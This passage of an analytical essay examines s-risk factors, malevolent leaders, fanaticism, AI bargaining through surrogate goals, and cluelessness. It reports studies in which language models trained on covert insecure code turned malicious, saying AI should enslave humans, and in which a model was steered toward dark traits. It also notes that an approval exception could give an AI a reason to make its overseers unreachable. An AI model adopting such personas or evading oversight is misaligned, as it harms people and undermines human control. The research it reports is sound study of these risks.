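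A reader who works on British government institutions thought the essay had dismissed political reform too quickly as a crowded field. Many groups promote democracy, but few work on measures aimed specifically at malevolent leaders, such as having people vote for parties rather than individual leaders. The authors welcomed this and said they had written little about politics because they knew little about it.

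The most serious objection was that institutions explain atrocities better than personalities do. The critic argued that a dictator must keep a few powerful supporters loyal, and that violence is often a rational way to stay in power. He or she said Saddam Hussein was the fifth Iraqi leader to take power by coup in 21 years, so even a kinder man in his position might have purged his generals. The critic also said that torture is more common in autocracies with several parties than in one-party states, which is hard to explain by rulers' sadism. Another reader replied that the data covered only 1985 to 1996, long after Hitler, Stalin and Mao, and that the difference was only about 30% of a standard deviation. The critic agreed that personality could still explain a lot.

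The institutional view also makes AI more worrying. If the main constraint on a dictator is the need to keep supporters loyal, AI systems that could replace soldiers, police and officials would remove much of that constraint, and the ruler's personality would matter more than in the past.

Another objection concerned base rates. If atrocities require a leader from the most malevolent 1% of people, the chance that three randomly chosen leaders would all qualify is one in a million. But leaders aren't randomly chosen. If malevolent people are $r$ times as likely as others to gain power in an unstable country, the probability that its leader is malevolent is

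$$\frac{0.01r}{0.01r + 0.99}$$

This is 50% when $r = 99$, the ratio one reader suggested, but only about 8% when $r = 9$. Nobody knows the true ratio. Hitler, Stalin and Mao also aren't a fair sample of leaders, because they became the standard examples by doing so much harm.

Althaus and Baumann call preventing malevolent people from rising to power "robustly positive" on almost all moral views. *Sadism and s-risks from first principles* disputes this kind of claim, because reducing sadism rarely leaves everything else the same. For example, sadism might make a group less likely to survive and keep control of the distant future. Reducing it might then increase the number of powerful groups, and so the potential for conflict. This chain of events is very speculative, and unknown effects could go in either direction, so the objection mostly counts against the word "robustly".

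### Personality or fanaticism

In a later essay, Althaus and several co-authors describe ideological fanatics as people who are certain they possess the truth, divide the world into good people and evil enemies, and accept any amount of violence for their cause. They conclude that fanaticism was a major driver of eight of the ten deadliest atrocities since 1800. The exceptions are the First World War and King Leopold II's rule of the Congo.

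They counted only events with intentional mass killing, not accidental famines or pandemics, because they think deliberate killing reveals more about what people value. They estimate that 116 such events since 1800 each killed more than 100,000 people, 266 million in total. The ten worst account for 181 million of those deaths, or 68%, so a pattern in these ten matters a great deal.

The choice of cases affects the result. Starting in 1800 excludes most of the Atlantic slave trade and all of the Mongol conquests, which one reader blamed on an imbalance of power rather than ideology. The co-authors also split the Second World War into three entries, and admit that they aren't historians. A subtler problem is that their definition of a fanatic includes willingness to use violence, so anyone who commits mass murder for an ideology already meets one of the three conditions. This makes the finding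 less surprising than it sounds, though not circular, because the other two conditions still have to be shown separately.

The finding mostly complements the emphasis on personality. The 2020 essay already acknowledged that fanatical ideologies plausibly had a much bigger impact on history than leaders' personalities. It focused on personality because tens of millions of people were already working against dangerous ideologies and political instability. The two explanations also overlap, since people with dark traits can hold moral convictions, as *What is malevolence?* (2024) points out. Hitler, Stalin and Mao are leading examples in both essays, so their crimes can't count as independent evidence for each explanation.

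But the later essay corrects the practical advice, because a test for dark traits could miss a sincere fanatic who would die for the cause. Such a person might cause extreme suffering without sadism, believing that sinners or traitors deserve it. DiGiovanni similarly lists retributive agents alongside malevolent ones as a possible source of agential s-risks.

### Malicious traits in AI systems

Althaus and Baumann suggest that an AI system might itself behave malevolently if training rewards such behaviour, for instance when many AI systems compete and the ruthless ones do better. An AI might also inherit a malevolent person's willingness to make threats.

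The Center on Long-Term Risk now has two main research agendas, one on malicious traits and one on bargaining. The first, the *Model Persona Research Agenda*, is about personas, bundles of traits that tend to occur together in a language model. The center used to focus on suffering that results from conflict between AI systems, but now also considers AI that might want to cause suffering for other reasons, so it puts more emphasis on sadism, spitefulness and punitiveness. If an AI system ends up with the wrong goals, the center would much rather it were indifferent to us than malicious. By mid-2026, the center had decided to narrow the agenda to malevolent personas, according to its *Summer Update 2026* (2026).

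Such traits can appear by accident. In one experiment listed in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research*, Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models to write insecure code without telling the user. The models then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions in up to 50% of cases, saying for example that AI should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. This fits the idea of personas, because the code was equally insecure in both cases, but writing it suggested bad character only when the user hadn't asked for it.

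In *Exploitation Without Deception*, Berg and Lulla (2026) deliberately produced dark traits in the language model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct by amplifying features related to Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. They found these features with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. They then tested the model with five psychological instruments. In new scenarios, the altered model was far more exploitative, aggressive and callous, with an average difference of more than ten standard deviations ($d = 10.62$). A model's answers may vary much less than those of different people, so this figure isn't really comparable with effect sizes from studies of people.

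The model's cognitive empathy, its ability to work out what others feel, remained intact. People with dark traits likewise often understand other people's feelings but don't care about them. The experiment shows that someone with access to a model's internals can make it callous without making it socially inept. It doesn't show that such traits would arise in ordinary training, and it left out sadism, the dark trait most directly connected with agential s-risks.

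### Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements

AI systems could also cause terrible suffering without any malice, by making threats and carrying them out. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (April 2026) gives an example of how bargaining might fail. Two AI systems each want part of some resource, and each can create a successor that will never accept less than 60%. If both do so before seeing what the other has done, no agreement is possible.

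A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how the parties bargain that makes all of them better off, whatever their original strategies were. Write $s$ for the original strategies, $f(s)$ for the changed ones, and $u_i$ for how well party $i$ does. Then, roughly, the requirement is

$$u_i(f(s)) \ge u_i(s) \quad \text{for every party } i \text{ and every } s$$

with a real gain where conflict would otherwise have been costly. The parties don't have to agree on what would be fair, which is the main attraction of the idea.

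The 2019 version of Baumann's essay names surrogate goals as one safeguard for powerful AI. Suppose an AI system would give up 10 units of territory to stop a rival from torturing simulated minds. Its designers could make its successor care slightly more about something harmless, such as whether the rival deletes a worthless file, than about the torture. The rival would then do best to threaten the file. The successor would still give up exactly 10 units, so neither side would lose bargaining power. If the rival carried out its threat, it would delete the file and nobody would suffer.

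Another example is simulated conflict. The parties bargain as before, but if they fail to agree, they accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. (The simulation had better not contain soldiers who can suffer.)

DiGiovanni expects advanced AI systems to use such methods by default, but isn't confident enough to consider the problem solved. One obstacle is that each side may demand more once failure is less harmful, much as an insured driver may take more risks. The other side would then have good reason to refuse to take part. A party could try to avoid this by making the same demands whether or not its counterpart takes part. This may not be enough, because a party might demand 60% in either case but have demanded only 50% if it had known in advance that the other side would refuse. Researchers disagree about whether this second kind of inflation also has to be ruled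 out. The parties might also insist on different improvements, which would recreate the original bargaining problem.

Developers could also block these methods by accident. If they forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval, and a war between AI systems then kills all humans, the surviving system could never adopt a surrogate goal, because nobody would be left to approve it. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system can't reach any humans, and thinks the added risk would be minimal. That seems optimistic, since the exception would give a system seeking to change its values a reason to make its overseers unreachable.

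*Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes how to test whether current models endorse commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements. The work is at an early stage, and the center says very limited staff capacity is holding it back.

Surrogate goals work only against someone who makes threats to gain something else, such as territory. That person doesn't care whether the threat is to torture someone or delete a file, but a sadist or someone who wants revenge does. The only protection against sadistic or vengeful actors is to keep them from gaining power or, in the case of AI, to avoid building it with such motives.

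## How the factors combine and whether the list can guide action

A sadist without advanced technology can only hurt people on Earth, and advanced technology is much less worrying in a peaceful world where many people want to prevent suffering. Baumann therefore worries most about worlds with several risk factors at once. He makes three claims about them:

- In 2019, Baumann guesses that a world with all four factors is more than four times as bad as a world with only one.
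- In 2022, he writes that two factors make an s-risk more than twice as likely as one factor does.
- Also in 2022, he finds it plausible that most of the expected s-risk lies in worlds where several factors coincide.

Under the first two claims, risk is superlinear, meaning it grows more than proportionally with the number of factors. The first claim covers both severity and probability, while the second covers only probability. The third also depends on how common the different worlds are.

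### Why the whole might exceed the sum

Baumann's main reason is that good conditions in one area can make up for bad conditions in another. The compromise argument is one example, since fair politics could protect victims even if few people care about them. He also thinks enforcing a few basic rules, such as bans on deliberate harm and threats, would plausibly prevent the worst outcomes even in a world with polarised values and little work on prevention. If many influential and thoughtful people try to avert s-risks, they will probably find a way even in difficult circumstances.

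His other reason, from the 2022 version, is that the factors cause one another. Polarisation and conflict can help a malevolent person rise to power, and their dictatorship would probably make s-risks harder to prevent.

These two reasons support different claims. If conflict often leads to malevolent dictatorship, worlds with both will be more common, which supports the third claim. But that link doesn't determine how much worse a world with both is than a world with one, so only compensation can support the first two claims.

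Compensation does support superlinear growth if s-risks happen only when several safeguards all fail. Suppose each factor triples the chance that a different safeguard fails. Then one factor makes an s-risk three times as likely, and two make it nine times as likely. But some factors may cause s-risks independently. If a war and a sadistic ruler could each cause one alone, a world with both has roughly the sum of the two risks. Baumann's examples are mostly about safeguards, so superlinear growth is plausible, but it probably doesn't hold for every pair of factors.

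### A worked illustration

A simple model, which is not Baumann's, makes it easier to see how strong the claims are. Let $b > 0$ be the risk in a world with no factors, and $R(k)$ the risk with $k$ factors. If each factor adds the same amount $a$, then

$$\frac{R(4)}{R(1)} = \frac{b+4a}{b+a} < 4 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{R(2)}{R(1)} = \frac{b+2a}{b+a} < 2$$

so the first two claims are both false. If each factor instead multiplies the risk by $m$, then $R(k) = b\,m^k$. The 2019 claim requires $m^3 > 4$, so $m$ must be above about 1.6. The 2022 claim about two factors requires $m > 2$, so it is the stronger of the two.

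For the third claim, suppose the four factors are independent and each is present with probability 0.2. About 18% of worlds then have two or more factors. The last column of the table gives the share of all risk that lies in those worlds.

| $m$ | Four factors against one | Two factors against one | Risk in worlds with two or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.8 | 5.8 times | 1.8 times | 37% |
| 2 | 8 times | 2 times | 41% |
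| 3 | 27 times | 3 times | 57% |
| 5 | 125 times | 5 times | 77% |

The share passes one half when $m$ is about 2.5. When $m$ is 2.2, the first two claims are true but the third is false, so the third needs its own defence.

Baumann notes that the factors can cause one another, which can supply part of it. Suppose a fifth of worlds are troubled and have each factor with probability 0.6, while the rest have each factor with probability 0.1. The average probability is still 0.2, but with $m = 2$ the share rises from 41% to 57%.

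The model wrongly treats technology like the other three factors. Human-caused s-risks are nearly impossible without technology, so nearly all of the risk lies in worlds that already have one factor. If the other three are independent, each with probability 0.2, and $m = 2$, about 70% of the risk lies in worlds with technology and at least one more factor. This makes the third claim easier to believe but less interesting, because the claim holds partly because the list includes a near-necessary condition.

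### Keeping a safe distance

If we don't know which s-risk is most likely, we could try to stay away from all of them. Magnus Vinding (2022), in *Reasoned Politics*, calls this the bounding approach. He pictures humanity in a landscape with many dimensions, each representing a different kind of worst-case risk. The aim is to build a wall around the safe region and have each generation strengthen and revise it. We can move away from the danger without knowing exactly where it begins.

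Teo Ajantaival (2025), in *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction*, combines the bounding approach with Baumann's factors and advises keeping every risk factor at a safe level rather than eliminating one. Ajantaival infers this from superlinearity because, if the worst dangers come from combinations, we should avoid high levels of several factors at once. People sometimes credit Vinding with this advice, but his dimensions are kinds of risk rather than risk factors.

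This doesn't quite follow. Suppose the risk is proportional to the product of the four factors' levels. Halving all four cuts the risk to a sixteenth, but so does halving one of them four times. If we could eliminate one factor, the risk would be zero whatever happened to the other three. So compensation between factors, taken alone, is just as good an argument for working on only one factor.

Ajantaival's advice makes sense if we also assume that later halvings are harder than earlier ones, which is usually true of social problems, and that we might be wrong about a factor. If there is a 20% chance, independently for each factor, that reducing it does nothing, then four halvings of one factor leave an expected 25% of the original risk, while one halving of each of four factors leaves about 13%. Spreading the effort is therefore a good hedge, even if every halving requires the same effort.

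### Proxies and protective factors

Because nobody can measure how a law passed today will affect suffering in a thousand years, Vinding suggests judging policies by proxies that are easier to estimate than future suffering. He treats Baumann's risk factors as negative proxies, which we want to reduce, and adds three positive ones, which we want to increase: cooperation, better values, and the capacity to reduce suffering. That capacity excludes technologies that would mostly increase suffering, especially in the wrong hands.

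Vinding warns that values have more room to get worse than to get better, because most people already lean at least slightly towards reducing others' suffering. A campaign that improves many people's values a little could therefore do more harm than good if it provokes a few people into becoming vindictive.

As a first approximation, Vinding would judge a policy by its combined score on the proxies. If factors multiply, the size of each effect matters a lot. A policy that halves the risk by reducing conflict but triples it by helping malevolent people gain power leaves the risk 50% higher, although a simple tally would show one improvement and one setback.

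Ajantaival would organise practical work mostly around protective factors, partly because people find it easier to build something than to prevent a distant disaster, where even complete success has no visible result. Protective factors can also attract allies, since people who have never heard of s-risks may still want less fanaticism, wider moral concern, or institutions that are better at finding the truth.

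Ajantaival also hopes that proxies will make progress measurable, but this is the weakest part of the case. Wider moral concern is hard to measure, since people's survey answers may not match their behaviour. He warns against optimising a proxy at the expense of the real goal, and says there is no clear consensus on which proxies are best. He published the essay with Baumann's organisation and thanks Baumann for comments, so his use of the list isn't independent confirmation of it.

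### Missing data and factors that work both ways

Vinding concedes that data often can't settle which policies reduce suffering, so we have to rely heavily on theory. This is a bigger problem for combinations of factors than for single factors, because four factors that can each be present or absent make sixteen combinations, and nobody has observed an s-risk under any of them.

The third claim is very sensitive to the missing numbers. With $m = 2$ and independent factors, worlds with two or more factors contain about 5% of the risk if each factor has probability 0.05, and 89% if each has probability 0.5. Knowing only that reducing each factor helps is enough to justify some work on each, but not to decide how to divide a budget between them.

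Sometimes it is unclear even whether a factor raises or lowers risk. In *The Precipice*, Ord points out that some variables increase existential risk over part of their range and decrease it over another. He says we may need to treat these as a more complex kind of factor. Economic growth might be one, if escaping stagnation makes a society safer but very fast growth brings dangerous technologies too early.

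Ord was writing about existential risk, but several of Baumann's factors seem to have the same problem. Compassion among the powerful, surveillance and the offence-defence balance can each be dangerous at either extreme.

A variable like this can still guide action if we know which side of the safest point we are on. We almost certainly have too little concern for artificial minds, but it's much less obvious whether we have too much or too little surveillance. The bounding approach handles such variables better than a plain list does, because it aims for a safe region and doesn't assume that less of something is always better.

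### Cluelessness

A more radical objection is that we can't tell whether *any* action makes the long-term future better or worse. Philosophers call this cluelessness. The argument applies to all impartial altruism, and it casts doubt on Baumann's assumption that people can judge general conditions even when they can't judge specific scenarios.

DiGiovanni suggested two ways around the problem in his 2023 guide. People could try to prevent near-term events that would lock in conditions for later suffering, or they could leave future generations better able to deal with s-risks themselves. He has since rejected both. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, argues roughly as follows:

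1. To prefer one action to another on impartial grounds, we need reason to expect that its total consequences, across the whole cosmos, are better.
2. If our understanding of the consequences is too coarse, we can't say that either action is better, or that they are equally good.
3. Our understanding of any two actions is that coarse, partly because there are important possibilities that we have never thought of.
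4. So we have no impartial altruistic reason to prefer any action to any other.

Suppose a programme against polarisation prevents 2 units of expected suffering through the routes we know about. The unknown routes might prevent up to 10 more units or cause up to 10, and any single number in between would be arbitrary. The total effect is then somewhere between 12 units prevented and 8 units caused, so we can't say whether the programme helps. DiGiovanni (2025) defends a model of this kind in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*.

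DiGiovanni rejects the reply that unknown benefits and harms cancel out and leave the 2 units, because not knowing the direction of the unknown effects is different from knowing that they balance. A newly discovered consideration should also change our view of those still undiscovered, and there is no reason why it would leave them exactly balanced. The commenter Robi Rahman saw this as good news, because information about the direction of our errors would let us correct them. DiGiovanni replied that the information points in several directions and that it is unclear how to weigh it.

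Vinding argues in reply, and Ajantaival agrees, that great uncertainty about outcomes needn't mean great uncertainty about strategies. Chess players can't foresee the final position, but they know losing the queen for nothing is usually bad. This reply works well for chess because players have seen many games end. DiGiovanni trusts intuitions where people understand the mechanisms deeply and have a record of success in similar cases, and he thinks we have neither for the distant future. Baumann says work on s-risks lacks clear feedback loops, so his position here is closer to DiGiovanni's than to the chess player's.

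The third premise still looks too strong. It requires the unknown effects to be large and ambiguous enough to swamp the known ones for *every* pair of actions, including training an AI to be sadistic and training it not to be. Another commenter, Elias Schmied, doubted that the proposed downsides of promoting wisdom and cooperation could outweigh the intuitive benefits. DiGiovanni says only that we are "probably" clueless about all such comparisons. The debate continues, and Tremlett and Aldred (2026), in *Announcing*, offered $7,000 in prizes for critiques and comments, and up to $50,000 more for an exceptional entry.

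Some replies to cluelessness preserve a basis for altruism but not for using Baumann's list. Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, develop ways to set aside consequences we are clueless about. DiGiovanni thinks that someone who does this should arguably work on near-term problems, so the distant suffering that motivates the list might no longer affect their decisions. Vinding, in *A virtue-based approach to reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness*, doubts that we are clueless, but argues that people who are could still be guided by virtues. Compassion is a reason to help a suffering pig, whatever happens in other galaxies, but it isn't enough to determine which of four risk factors to reduce.

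A milder version of the worry already affects practical work. The Center on Long-Term Risk is developing tools to judge whether interventions, including its own, would reduce s-risks or make things worse, because many intuitive approaches can have unintended consequences.

### Choosing between interventions

Baumann's 2019 essay ends with questions for further research: how likely each of the four factors is, how AI will change it, and how best to reduce it in practice. Even someone who accepts all four factors needs answers to these questions to rank interventions, and the essay doesn't provide them.

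The breadth of the list makes ranking harder. "Conflict and hostility", for example, covers a neighbourhood mediation scheme, a nuclear treaty and research on how AI systems bargain. Many people already work on polarisation for other reasons, so some of the best ways to reduce s-risks may be less neglected than they look, as DiGiovanni notes. He thinks targeted work, such as designing AI systems that are less prone to destructive conflict, might be preferable because it has fewer unintended effects. Broad work, such as promoting stable institutions, could improve a wider range of futures.

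The list is most defensible as a screening tool. People can use it to spot proposals that reduce one danger by increasing another, and it can serve as a reminder to AI researchers that politics matters too. People need much more specific estimates of cost and effect to choose between two good proposals.

### How much priority s-risks deserve

Many people who want to improve the long-term future prioritize preventing extinction. 80,000 Hours guesses that futures worse than extinction are much less likely than extinction itself. Agents generally seek happiness and avoid suffering, which is one reason to expect this. But extreme suffering may be simpler to produce than a flourishing future, which might require many things to go right at once, such as justice and beauty as well as happiness.

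Part of this disagreement is about definitions. 80,000 Hours thinks a large future could well contain vastly more suffering than Earth has seen so far. That would count as an s-risk under Baumann's definition even if most lives went well. The low estimate from 80,000 Hours is for futures so bad that extinction would be better.

Whether to prioritize preventing s-risks or extinction also depends partly on moral views. Suppose a good future has value $V$, extinction has value 0, and an s-risk has value $-kV$. Replacing extinction with a good future gains $V$, while replacing an s-risk with one gains $(1+k)V$. If extinction is 100 times as likely, preventing all s-risks is worth more than preventing extinction only if $k$ is above 99. Someone who gives equal weight to happiness and suffering might put $k$ near 1 for a future as miserable as the good one is happy, but someone who thinks no amount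 of happiness makes up for torture will put it far higher. Priorities also depend on how easily people can reduce each risk, and 80,000 Hours estimates that fewer than 50 people worldwide work explicitly on s-risks.

Another argument for prioritizing extinction risks is that survivors could reflect on their values and decide later how much suffering matters. DiGiovanni describes the counterargument that s-risks tend to occur in futures no longer guided by typical human values, so survival wouldn't preserve that choice. For instance, if AI systems permanently disempower humans, later reflection by humans won't help the victims.

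In *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters* (2025), Simon Knutsson, who is affiliated with Baumann's organisation and Stockholm University, approaches the trade-off through the ethics of imposing risks on others. He considers it especially wrong to expose people to extreme harm without their consent for someone else's "pure benefit", meaning a benefit that doesn't reduce anything bad. For example, it seems right to endanger pedestrians slightly by driving a little less carefully to get an injured person to hospital, but not to make someone's pleasure more intense.

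Knutsson thinks settling space to create happy lives is like the second case. The victims in a terrible future would be different individuals from those who would have flourished in a good one, so nobody could tell the victims that they had gambled for their own sake. He concludes that measures to prevent extinction should generally be limited to those that also reduce, or at least don't increase, the risk of large-scale severe suffering.

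This conclusion is more persuasive for space settlement than for extinction. Knutsson counts the deaths in a violent extinction as billions of personal disasters, so preventing them isn't a pure benefit. By the reasoning in his hospital example, saving eight billion people could justify a small increase in some other risk. He might answer that s-risks are so much larger that even a small increase is too much, but that depends on the size and probability of the harm, which the two sides already dispute.

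In practice, the conflict may be smaller than it looks. Knutsson recommends helping victims of aggressive wars in ways that also strengthen their defences, which might discourage future wars and so reduce both kinds of risk. But given Baumann's worry about strong defence, helping victims resist an invasion would be better than making every government invulnerable.
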